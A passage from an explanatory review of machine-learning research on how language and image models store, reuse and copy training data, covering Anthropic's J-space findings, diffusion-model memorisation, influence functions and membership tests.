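Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h(final, t′) is the residual stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how a tiny change in h(ℓ, t) would affect h(final, t′). The researchers averaged it over many positions in 1,000 texts, which removes effects specific to one text and keeps those typical of the model.

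To read an activation vector h, they calculated

scores = U × norm(J(ℓ) × h)

where U is the unembedding and "norm" is the model's usual rescaling. The highest scores give a list of words that h disposes the model to say. Each row of U × J(ℓ) is the direction for one token.

The J-space at a layer is the set of vectors made by adding together a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. It accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Despite its name, it is not a separate region of the network, because it shares its units with everything else the model represents.

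For example, the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, which was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Like the swap from Texas to California in Haiku, this shows that the model used the intermediate concept. Similar swaps worked for 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5.

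Gurnee and colleagues also checked whether these directions mattered more than others. They found representations of intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each one into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part made up about 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when the researchers stopped that swap from affecting the J-space in later layers.

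### What survives without the J-space

To suppress the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens directions at each position from the residual stream across a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was already likely to say next, so that the test would measure the effect of losing unspoken concepts and not just answers.

Even with suppression across the widest range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 was about as good as before at answering multiple-choice knowledge questions, finding answers in a passage, judging whether sentences were grammatical, classifying sentiment and picking the odd one out. Its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. It also became worse at translation, summarising, analogies, decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets and answering trivia questions, performing well below the smaller Haiku 4.5 without suppression.

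On school maths problems, the model performed much better when it could write out its reasoning than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing down intermediate results reduces the need to hold them in the J-space.

Two tasks can require the same information even though only one of them uses the J-space. The researchers showed Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when it had to continue the passage. The model must also have represented the passage's language in another form, which the swap did not change.

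The results for factual recall are mixed. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, lists recalling simple facts among the tasks that do not involve the J-space. The multiple-choice results fit that claim, but the results on trivia questions, where the model had to produce the answer itself, do not.

Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge limits to the lens. It can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, and a list of active words doesn't show how they are related. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and they don't know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. They also can't reliably predict which tasks will need the J-space. When they tried the same swaps with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 attempts produced the expected answer. Doubling the strength of the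 swaps raised this to 101.

### Commentary and reproductions

The word "workspace" comes from global workspace theory, a theory of consciousness. According to this theory, the brain has many specialised processes that work without our awareness, and we become conscious of information when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can use. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to this workspace but take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

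Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the theory, consider the discovery a landmark. In their part of the commentary that Anthropic invited (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*), they also point out an important difference from the brain. Their theory predicts neurons specialised for the workspace, with long connections to distant areas, but in Claude the same units carry both J-space content and everything else. If Claude has separate machinery for reasoning, that machinery uses separate directions but shares its units with the rest of the model.

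Researchers at Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies possible consciousness in AI, doubt that the evidence establishes a single workspace. In their commentary, they accept that some representations have a special role in reasoning and verbal reports, but argue that several independent mechanisms could make these representations available. The lens would still group them together, because it selects representations by their effect on future words.

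Neel Nanda, who studied the modular addition and Othello networks and now leads a team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the lens gives an approximate view of it, but is less sure about the finer claims. One worry is that the directions for "France" and "Paris" might be similar, so swapping the country would partly swap the answer too. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer, which is evidence against this. But in some of the prompts Nanda examined in Qwen, the two swaps were about equally effective.

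*J-Space* (2026), an article on the AI platform Hugging Face, reports a smaller reproduction on Google's Gemma 3 4B. For a prompt about the animal that spins webs, the lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, before words for body parts such as "legs" replaced it. A simpler lens, which applies the unembedding directly, showed "spider" only after layer 26. This supports the first lens as a way to read activations, but the example did not test whether the model used the concept.

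### Two cuts, but not a double dissociation

Neurologists have a standard test, called a double dissociation, for whether two abilities depend on different parts of the brain. If one patient can no longer read but still recognises faces, and another has the opposite problem, the two abilities probably rely on partly different parts of the brain. One patient alone is weaker evidence, because reading might be harder than recognising faces and so suffer first from any damage.

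The curvature edit removed most of OLMo's ability to recite but kept its ability to solve logic problems. Suppressing the J-space would show the reverse if it impaired reasoning and left recitation intact. But none of the fourteen tasks that Gurnee and colleagues used to measure the effects of suppression involved reciting memorised passages. Claude could still predict most ordinary text after suppression, which makes it plausible that recitation would survive but doesn't show that it would.

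Some simple associations may also need the J-space. Dehaene and Naccache describe a preliminary experiment in which the first word of a sequence determined the last. For instance, "violin" always led to "river". Suppressing the J-space made the model worse at predicting the last word when other words separated it from the first, but not when the two were next to each other.

The two studies also used "reasoning" to mean different things. In Merullo and colleagues' example of a logic problem, OLMo wrote out its steps. The J-space matters most when a model has to reason silently, and Claude needed it less for maths problems when it could reason in writing. OLMo's good results on logic therefore don't show that it could still answer the question about the spider's legs after the curvature edit.

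Some abilities, most clearly answering trivia questions, suffered from both interventions. This is hard to explain if copying and reasoning are entirely separate. One possibility is that the interventions damage different stages of the same process. To name a basketball player's team, a model has to retrieve the fact from its weights and then make it available to the layers that produce the answer. The curvature edit may damage the stored fact, while suppressing the J-space may block its use.

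The two cuts may be in the same part of the network. The J-space in Claude has meaningful content from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. The three layers that Merullo and colleagues edited are about three-quarters of the way through OLMo. If OLMo has a J-space at similar depths, their edit changed weights within that range.

Researchers could settle much of this by doing both removals on the same model and testing recitation, written reasoning and silent reasoning after each. OLMo would be a good candidate because its weights and training data are public and Anthropic has released code for the lens.

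### Where memorised text is stored

If a model used dedicated components to recite memorised texts, researchers should be able to find them. BalancedSubnet searches for individual MLP weights that a model needs to recite a given list of texts, but not to predict other text, and switches them off. In OLMo, it greatly reduced recitation of similar passages and harmed arithmetic much less than the curvature edit did.

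But BalancedSubnet left 60% of the historical quotations intact, so it had not found a general mechanism for recitation. When prompted with memorised passages, the edited model often produced nonsense, such as the word "measure" over and over. It may still store the text but have learned to output nonsense when it detects these passages.

Other studies have found memorisation in more specific places. In 2023, Pratyush Maini and colleagues found that image classifiers could depend on a handful of neurons, scattered across layers, to remember an unusual example. In 2024, Niklas Stoehr and colleagues identified an attention head in a small language model that seemed especially important for reciting paragraphs. It attended mainly to rare words, which help to identify a text. But they found that memorisation as a whole was spread over many layers and components.

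A neuron or head can be necessary for reciting a text without storing the text itself. For example, a head that picks out rare words could help the model recognise a passage, while other components supply the words that follow. Jing Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that recitation relies heavily on a model's general ability to predict language. Merullo and colleagues also conclude that memorisation is hard to pinpoint and probably widely distributed, though its traces are stronger in some layers and directions than in others.

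### When memorised facts become usable

A strict division between memory and reasoning would also make it hard for a model to reason with what it had memorized. Balesni and colleagues observed roughly this in their experiments, where models could combine separately learned facts about spouses and birthplaces only by writing out the steps.

Rote learning does not always have this result. In 2025, Qinyuan Wu and colleagues trained language models to memorise pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, which gave no information about how the names were related. They then trained the models on a few meaningful questions about some of the pairs. After that, the models could answer the same kind of question about other pairs they had learned only by rote. The later training taught the models to use facts already stored in their weights.

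That experiment concerned single facts, and combining facts seems to require more than learning each one. Karmim and colleagues trained models that could recall the single facts about everyone, but could combine them only for people who had appeared in training texts that combined facts.

Nanda's commentary suggests a possible explanation. If many parts of a network produce and use a concept such as "basketball", sharing one direction for it is efficient. If only one component ever uses a piece of information, that information may stay in a format the rest of the network can't read. A fact learned from one repeated sentence might be stored this way until training rewards the model for using it elsewhere. Researchers could test this with the J-lens by checking whether the spouse's name appears in the middle layers when a model answers a two-step question correctly and is missing when the model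 fails.

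## Image generators and their training pictures

Diffusion models are a common kind of image generator. A diffusion model that reached the lowest possible error on its training pictures could only reproduce those pictures. Real diffusion models produce new pictures, so they must fall short of that optimum, and researchers have tried to work out how.

### Making a picture from noise

During training, a program takes a picture x, adds random noise z to every pixel, and gives the network the result:

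y = x + σz

The number σ sets the strength of the noise. The network estimates the original picture, and training reduces the average squared difference between the estimate and x. (Some versions also dim the picture as the noise grows, or have the network estimate the noise instead.)

To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise. The network's first estimate is a blur, because almost any picture could be hidden by so much noise. The program moves the noisy picture partway towards the estimate, asks for a new estimate at a lower noise level, and repeats this until no noise is left. In text-to-image systems, a written prompt also steers the estimates.

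### Why a perfect denoiser copies

Many training pictures could have produced the same noisy input. The estimate with the lowest average squared error is an average of all of them, weighted by how close each one is to the input:

estimate(y) = Σ wᵢ xᵢ

wᵢ = exp(−|y − xᵢ|² / 2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−|y − xⱼ|² / 2σ²)

When σ is large, the weights are nearly equal. As σ shrinks, small differences in distance matter more, until one picture has almost all the weight.

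Suppose that each "picture" is a single number and the training set contains only −1 and +1. The formula then simplifies to

estimate(y) = tanh(y / σ²)

The table follows a starting value of 0.60. Each time the noise halves, the value moves halfway to the current estimate.

| Noise σ | Current value y | Weight on +1 | Weight on −1 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.15 |
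| 1 | 0.37 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.125 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The value ends at +1, as it does from every other positive start. Every negative start ends at −1. *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* (Kamb and Ganguli, 2024) describes the cause as a feedback loop. As the value gets closer to a training point, that point gets more weight and pulls harder. The same happens with real pictures, however many are in the training set.

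A network that can't represent this formula behaves differently. If it could learn only straight lines, its best estimate for the two points would be y / (1 + σ²), and the same start would end near 0.23, which is not in the training set. In *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, Levine and Weiss (2026) prove that a linear denoiser always produces samples that follow a bell curve with the same mean and spread as its training data. Whether 0.23 is a good new example depends on where the data came from. It would be plausible if −1 and +1 were temperatures, but not if they stood for "no" and "yes".

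### Mosaics of patches

Kamb and Ganguli asked what the best possible denoiser would be under two restrictions. Its estimate for a pixel can depend only on a patch of the noisy picture around that pixel, and it must treat a patch the same way wherever the patch occurs. Both restrictions are typical of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture.

The answer is the same weighted average, but over patches. For each pixel, the formula compares the surrounding patch with every same-sized patch in the training pictures and averages their central pixels, giving closer matches more weight. Distant parts of the picture can therefore end up matching pieces of different training pictures. The second restriction alone would allow much less novelty, since the model could only return whole training pictures shifted sideways or up and down.

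Kamb and Ganguli illustrate this with two training pictures, one all black and one all white. The ideal denoiser can again produce only these two pictures. A denoiser that works on patches of 3 × 3 pixels can produce any picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch centred on it. This allows stripes two pixels wide, where at least six of the nine pixels in each patch match the middle one, but rules out a lone white pixel on black, since eight of the nine pixels in its patch are black. The number of possible pictures grows exponentially with their size.

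To compare the theory with real networks, the researchers gave both the same starting noise and compared the finished pictures one by one. They tested two convolutional designs, ResNets and U-Nets, on four collections of small pictures: handwritten digits, clothing, everyday objects and animals, and faces. Across the eight combinations of design and collection, the median r² was between 0.89 and 0.96, where 1 would be a perfect match. The theory depended on the trained networks for its patch size, which the researchers set by measuring how much of the picture affected each pixel. This area shrank as generation went on.

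The theory also predicted mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Late in the process, the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so one part of the picture can become a leg regardless of how many legs there already are.

The match was weaker for a U-Net with attention layers, which bring in information from the whole picture. The median r² was 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. Where the theory predicted a jumble of patches, this network often produced a recognisable object. A follow-up, *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026), found that patch models also predict U-Nets with attention and diffusion transformers, with a median r² of about 0.85 to 0.93, but only early in training. The agreement peaked after 10 to 30 passes through the data and then slowly declined.

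A mosaic is a kind of copying, since every finished pixel in the theory has the same value as the central pixel of some training patch. But using the formula requires the whole training set, while a network has only its weights. Kamb and Ganguli derived the formula from the two restrictions and did not look for stored patches inside the networks. The close match between the formula's images and the networks' images shows that the networks compute nearly the same function, which they could do without storing individual patches.

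### Where the restriction comes from

Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, dispute that networks rely on nearby pixels because they are convolutional. They found a similar pattern in the best linear denoiser, which has no built-in preference for nearby pixels but relies on them because neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike. In collections of aligned faces, distant pixels matter too, because an eye on one side predicts an eye on the other. *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, reports that researchers could change which pixels a network relied on by making imperceptible edits to its training pictures. It also reports that the most accurate formula so far combines the two accounts, using Kamb and Ganguli's weighted average with areas derived from the data.

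Levine and Weiss argue that neither account is enough. They trained several U-Nets on the same 1,000 faces and varied how many times the network shrinks the picture before enlarging it again, which affects how much of the picture each pixel depends on. The network produced new and fairly realistic faces with three rounds of shrinking, the usual number. It mostly returned training pictures with four rounds, and produced badly distorted faces with two. Data alone cannot explain these differences, because every network had the same training set. The size of the area each pixel depends on cannot explain the results alone either, because using fewer channels or treating the edges differently also altered the faces considerably without changing that size.

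Hunt and colleagues worked out that a patch model starts to copy when a noisy patch contains enough information to identify the training picture it came from. Picking one picture out of 1,024 takes 10 bits of information, and picking one out of about a million takes 20. A blurry patch of cheek might provide 5 bits and fit dozens of faces, while a larger patch with an eye and an earring might provide 15. The larger patch would lead to copying with 1,024 training pictures but not with a million. The rule is exact only for very large training sets and patches, and it leaves out other influences, such as a network's bias towards linear functions.

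### Two networks, one face

If a network has learned what faces look like in general, the particular faces it trained on should matter little. In *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this by training pairs of U-Nets on non-overlapping sets of celebrity photographs and giving both networks the same starting noise.

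With up to 100 training pictures each, the networks produced near-copies of their own pictures. With 1,000, they produced distorted versions of them. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, which no longer resembled the pictures in either set. Networks retrieving stored photographs could not have done this, because the two had been trained on different photographs. They also had little room to store them, since each set of 100,000 contained 640 million pixels, about 84 for each of a network's 7.6 million weights.

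Two networks can also agree because they share a bias. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found a bias towards smooth regions and contours. When they shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way, which destroys contours but loses no information, the networks became much worse at removing noise.

### Why copying starts later with more pictures

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) tracked U-Nets as they trained on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale faces. They counted a generated picture as memorised if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

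In a network with 4 million weights, picture quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the number of training pictures. Copying began after about 300 steps per training picture:

start of copying ≈ 300 × number of training pictures

With 1,000 training pictures, the network produces good new faces between training steps 100,000 and 300,000. With 10,000, it continues to do so until about step 3 million. With fewer than about 330, it starts copying before its pictures are good.

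Larger training sets delay copying even when the network has seen each picture equally often. Bonnaire and colleagues showed this by using every picture at every step, which ruled out the obvious explanation that a network with more training pictures copies later because it sees each one less often.

They attribute the delay to the shape of the ideal denoiser. In the example with −1 and +1, the estimate passes through zero with a slope of 1/σ². The slope is 0.25 when σ is 2 but 16 when σ is 0.25, so the curve becomes almost a step. Thousands of pictures produce a function with many such steps. Networks tend to learn smooth functions first, and a smooth function that fits the training pictures gives sensible estimates between them. Networks learn the steps much later, and take longer to do so when there are more pictures. If the set is too large for the network, the network cannot represent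 the steps and never fully memorises the pictures.

This order is the reverse of grokking. The measurements cover networks with 1 to 16 million weights, mostly trained with a simpler method than the usual one. With the usual method, the same two stages appeared on artificial data after far fewer training steps.

Copying may also begin gradually. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained networks on separate sets of 1,024 faces and compared the pictures the networks made from the same noise. As training went on, the pictures first became more alike, then began to drift apart, and some took on features of the nearest face in the network's own training set. The drift started while the networks were still getting better at removing noise from unseen pictures, so the usual check for overfitting would not have caught it. Almost none of the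 generated faces counted as memorised under the one-third rule. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports a related gap in state-of-the-art models. They reconstruct training pictures better than unseen ones, and the gap grows as training continues, whether or not the models ever output a copy.

Marion and Wu (2026) argue in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* that memorisation and generalisation are incompatible in diffusion models, because a model that has fully memorised its training set produces only copies. This is true once memorisation is complete, but Garnier-Brun and colleagues found that before then, a network can improve on new pictures while also becoming biased towards its training pictures.

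### Copies from Stable Diffusion

Large image generators can reproduce some of their training pictures. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023) showed this for Stable Diffusion, the model in the Getty case. The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in its training data and generated 500 pictures from each. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so they looked for captions where at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical. They found 109 near-copies of training pictures, including a portrait of the evangelist Ann Graham Lotz generated from her name.

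That is about one in 3,200 of the captions they tried, and most of the extracted pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. The researchers also extracted three of the 500 most unusual training pictures from Imagen, a larger Google model, even though each appeared only once.

Researchers asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama. The result was clearly Obama but not close to any training photograph, so they did not count it as a copy. The model had learned what he looks like without reproducing a particular picture.

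### One picture, learned gradually

*From Gist to Verbatim* (Saglietti, Giammanco and colleagues, November 2026) tracks a model's output from this kind of general likeness to an exact copy. The researchers left all the weights of Stable Diffusion 2.1 unchanged and trained only eight added vectors, 8,192 numbers in total, which steer the model much as a prompt does. They trained the vectors on one picture, without a caption.

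At first the vectors had almost no effect. Then the model produced other subjects in the style of the target picture. Next it produced the right subject, such as a particular person, but with different poses, clothes and lighting. By about step 2,500, it produced the target picture from any starting noise.

The researchers repeated this with 30 pictures of animals, vehicles and faces. They used an image-recognition network to measure how far the generated pictures were from the target in content, and Stable Diffusion's own compressed version of the picture to measure how far they were in surface detail. Surface detail typically took about 21 times as many steps as content to get halfway to its final level. With one vector instead of eight, the model learned the content just as quickly but did not reproduce the picture in the time available.

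In the middle stage, the vectors worked rather like a caption. The researchers trained vectors for 30 people, each from a single picture, and used them to identify the same people in new poses and scenes. Accuracy rose to about 80%, compared with 3% for guessing, then fell back towards that level as the copies became exact. The vectors also became less useful for editing. Early on, the model could keep a changed pose or expression, but later it returned to the original picture.

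Stable Diffusion had generated most of the target pictures itself, so the vectors only had to specify something the model could already make. Photographs it had not generated followed the same order, but the middle stage shrank or disappeared for pictures very unlike its training data. Training on captions may also have taught Stable Diffusion to separate content from detail. A method that slightly adjusts the model's weights gave a similar middle stage, so the order does not depend on keeping the weights fixed.

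When the model first holds a copy depends on what counts as one. Vectors that can be used to identify one person among 30 have already memorised something about the training picture, but it is closer to a description of the person. Nobody could extract the picture at that stage, because each starting noise gives a different pose and different clothes. Extraction becomes possible only when different starting noises lead to the same picture. Even then, the 8,192 numbers are a copy only in combination with Stable Diffusion, which supplies everything they leave out. The description becomes a copy gradually, as the remaining differences shrink, and in many runs the surface detail was still improving when training stopped.

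## Tracing answers back to training documents

The vectors in that experiment were trained on a single picture, so the source of the copy was known. A language model trains on billions of documents, and researchers have two main ways to look for the ones an answer came from. Text matching searches the training data for exact phrases from the answer. Influence functions estimate how the answer's probability would change if a document had more weight in training. Text matching can find documents that didn't affect the answer and miss documents that affected it but share no phrases with it.

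### Searching for matching text

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a search tool for the OLMo models, whose developers publish the training data. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the tool searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. It traces a typical answer of about 450 tokens in four and a half seconds.

The tool is fast because it sorts all the endings of the training text alphabetically in advance. For the word "banana", the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Endings that start with the same letters, such as "an", are next to each other, so a program can find them the way a person finds a word in a dictionary. If the exact text is missing, an entry next to where it would be shares the longest possible beginning with it. One search from each position in the answer therefore finds the longest match that starts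 there. The tool then keeps the longest and most unusual matches and shows up to ten documents for each.

In one example, OLMo solved a competition problem that required calculating the number of ways to choose four things from ten. The line in which it calculated this number, 210, appears word for word in its training data. But Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as a cause of the output.

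The lack of a match is also weak evidence that the model did not copy. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace was ineffective at finding the source of code passages longer than 15 tokens once the variables were renamed, because each new name breaks the match.

### How influence functions work

Retraining a model without each document in turn would be far too expensive, so an influence function estimates a document's effect from the finished model. Suppose training has reached the weights with the lowest average loss. If document x then gets slightly more weight, the best weights shift a little towards predicting x. They shift furthest in directions where the loss on the other data is flat. If the shift also makes answer a more likely, x has a positive influence on a:

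influence of x on a = g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x)

Here g is the gradient of the loss on a text, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Giving x extra weight ε in training raises the answer's log-probability by about ε times the influence.

For example, suppose the gradients of the document and the answer are 0.2 and 0.3 along one direction. If the curvature there is 2, this direction adds 0.2 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.03 to the influence. If few other documents depend on the direction and the curvature is only 0.1, it adds 0.6.

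For a model with 7 billion weights, H would have 49 quintillion entries. Barez and colleagues explain that the formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum and that H has an inverse, and neither is usually true. Researchers therefore ask instead how the weights would respond to the extra emphasis on x if the model also had to stay close to its current weights and predictions. This replaces H with a similar matrix that always has an inverse.

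To make that matrix manageable, they treat the layers as independent and use EK-FAC, a refinement of the K-FAC approximation used in the curvature edit of OLMo. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, K-FAC stores about 34 million numbers instead of 280 trillion. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) tested EK-FAC on language models with up to 810 million parameters. EK-FAC's estimates matched the response they are meant to approximate better than a plain comparison of gradients did.

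### Factual and reasoning questions

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used this method on two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They ranked 5 million 512-token training documents by their influence on each answer.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions. For both models, 20 of the reasoning questions asked for the slope of a line through two points. The other 20 were two-step calculations, such as (7 − 4) × 7, for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. The models wrote out their steps, and the researchers measured the training documents' influence on the whole solution.

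| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions with the answer in the 500 most influential documents | 2 questions | none |
| Slope questions with the procedure in the 100 most influential documents | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The most influential document for the smaller model's answer about the tallest mountain was a trivia quiz that contained the question and the answer. For slope questions, influential documents included a short JavaScript program and an exam question that both gave the formula (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁).

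The researchers also compared how all 5 million documents influenced different questions. In the smaller model, the influence scores for pairs of slope questions had an average correlation of 0.32, where 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no relationship. For pairs of factual questions, the average was 0.06. A document that helps the model with one slope question therefore tends to help with others, while a document about Everest does little to help it name the larva of a housefly.

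Slope questions also look alike, so Ruis and colleagues added control questions that required no reasoning, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" The scores for this question had an average correlation of 0.05 with those for real slope questions. In the larger model, 138 of the 190 pairs of slope questions correlated more strongly than any slope question did with a question of another kind. For linear equations, only 34 of 190 pairs passed a similar test, and the researchers attribute most of that correlation to superficial similarities. Layout affected slope questions too. Two solutions with the same answer had a correlation of 0.55 when one used fewer line breaks.

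### What the rankings leave open

These results suggest that the models' reasoning draws more on shared procedures than on stored answers. The evidence, which is strongest for slopes, is indirect because the 5 million documents are only a sample of the training data. The models might depend on rare documents outside the sample that contain the answers. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic, partly because the sample contained answers to many individual steps.

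A wider search for the smaller model found 43 documents with the answer to a step, nine of which were in the top 0.02% for influence. It also found 73 documents with the answer to a factual question, 35 of which were in the top 0.02%. For the larger model, four of the seven documents with the answer to a step were in the top 0.02%, compared with 15 of the 17 with the answer to a factual question, so the contrast between steps and facts rests on very few documents.

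A model could also have memorised that 7 − 4 = 3 without depending much on any one document, because so many documents contain it. Repeated song lyrics cause the same problem for counterfactual memorisation. The rankings are evidence against stored solutions to whole problems, but they don't rule out a small table of stored sums like the one in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method also covers the MLP weights but holds attention fixed, and it leaves out the documents used for fine-tuning. Some rankings look noisy. For example, the top-ranked document for one of the larger model's slope questions was about a lunar eclipse. The two models' influence scores for the same questions had an average correlation of only 0.02, so the models seem to have relied on very different documents.

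### Checking influence by retraining

Ruis and colleagues could not afford to repeat the original training without the influential documents, but they tested the method on fine-tuning. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, then repeated the fine-tuning without the 2,000 most influential questions. Accuracy was 38% after this second run, compared with 57% when they removed 2,000 questions at random.

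Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, object that earlier studies, including the one above, did not check whether influential documents had the property that mattered. They trained one model on a full training set and another on the same set with every sentence of a certain kind removed, for example, sentences like "There are few cars". If only the first model learned the construction, it must have learned it from the removed sentences, and influence functions should find them. In small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, the documents with the highest influence scores were relevant on average but did not always have the property.

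Such documents may still matter. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied 15 points of grammar, such as the choice of "themselves" over "herself" in "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves". For each, they set aside sentences that showed the rule directly and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the training set. They then retrained the models from scratch.

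Accuracy fell further than when they removed similar sentences at random, for all 15 points of grammar and in all five models they tested. The median difference was about 12 percentage points. Removing the sentences that mattered for one rule had little effect on the others, so those sentences helped with that rule in particular. The models had learned each rule partly from sentences that did not contain it, and a search for matching text would have missed those sentences. But these models had only about 67 million parameters, and nobody has run the same test for reasoning in a model as large as Cohere's.

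Other results are less encouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites studies in which influence estimates for large language models only weakly matched the effects of changing the training data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) reports that BM25, a standard search method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query, beats gradient-based methods on some tests and loses to them on others.

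Tracing is difficult partly because "influence" can mean either how much each document contributed to the model that exists or what would happen after retraining on reshuffled data. These differ because documents a model sees late in training affect it more, as Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*.

Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, address the second question by estimating influence at many points during training. They compared texts the Pythia models could recite that had appeared more than five times in the training data with those that had appeared five times or fewer. Training on other data tended to undo the memorisation of the frequent texts, so the models had to be trained on them repeatedly. It had almost no effect on the rare texts, which may be why a few appearances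 were enough.

Another kind of experiment tests whether practising a procedure helps with new material. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that first training a model on sequences of balanced brackets raised its accuracy at finding a piece of information in a long text from 10% to 98%. The brackets contain no facts the model could reuse, so it must have learned something more general from them. This result makes the interpretation of the rankings from Cohere's models more plausible, though it doesn't confirm the rankings.

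### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership tests check only whether a model trained on a particular text. They usually calculate the probability the model assigns to the text and treat a high probability as evidence that the text was in the training data. These tests often do little better than chance. A model may train on a document only once among trillions of tokens, which barely changes the probability it assigns to that document. A text that wasn't in the training data can also get a high probability because it is easy to predict or closely resembles one that was.

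Some tests also appear to work for the wrong reason. If the training texts are older than the others, a program can tell them apart by their vocabulary without using the model. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026) therefore compared their results in *From Representation to Readout* with those of a "blind" classifier that used only the texts.

Membership tests try to detect whether a model was trained on a given text. Researchers found that a test's success depends on how the model learned from the text. They trained Qwen2 7B on 64 maths problems and held back 64 others, then measured how often a membership test gave a random training problem a higher score than a random held-back one. Guessing would give 0.5. The result was 0.908 after the model had trained twice on written solutions, but 0.494 when the researchers instead rewarded it for correct final answers.

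The test measured the probability of the written solutions, which the reward never took into account. Their probability fell by about the same amount for both groups of problems. But the model's accuracy rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the training problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others, so the training had affected the two groups differently in a way the test did not measure.

Dai and colleagues also tested whether a model's activations could be used to tell if a text was in its training data. On Wikipedia texts, a linear probe scored 0.78 around layer 20 of Qwen2 7B, well above the blind classifier's score. But the training texts were older than the others, so the probe may have picked up differences in content that the blind classifier missed. They also tested probes on two sets of texts from the later training of another model, Tulu 3, where they did not have to rely on dates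 to separate training texts from the others. Those probes scored only about 0.55 and 0.61 in the second-to-last layer.

A further experiment separated the information in the model's activations from the information that reaches its output. For each layer, the researchers compared how well a trained probe and the model's own unembedding could predict the next token of a solution. Ordinary fine-tuning on the solutions increased both kinds of information more for training problems than for others. The researchers also tried a membership test that uses reinforcement learning to make a model reconstruct suspected training texts, which mainly changed the information that reached the output. The model became worse at producing the solutions in general, but less so for problems it had trained on. The amount of information the probe could find changed about equally for training problems and others.

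## How many neurons of a current model can be read

The circuits for modular addition, induction and the capital of Texas each explain one ability. To explain a whole model this way, researchers would need units they can identify one by one, whatever the model is doing. The obvious candidates are neurons, the individual units in a model's MLP layers. In October 2026, a researcher wrote that about nine-tenths of the neurons in a current model have one main job. For years most researchers had thought that neurons were too muddled to read, a view this researcher had helped to establish and now called mistaken.

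### Why neurons looked unreadable

Researchers read a neuron by collecting the texts or pictures that activate it most and looking for a common feature, but sometimes they find none. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

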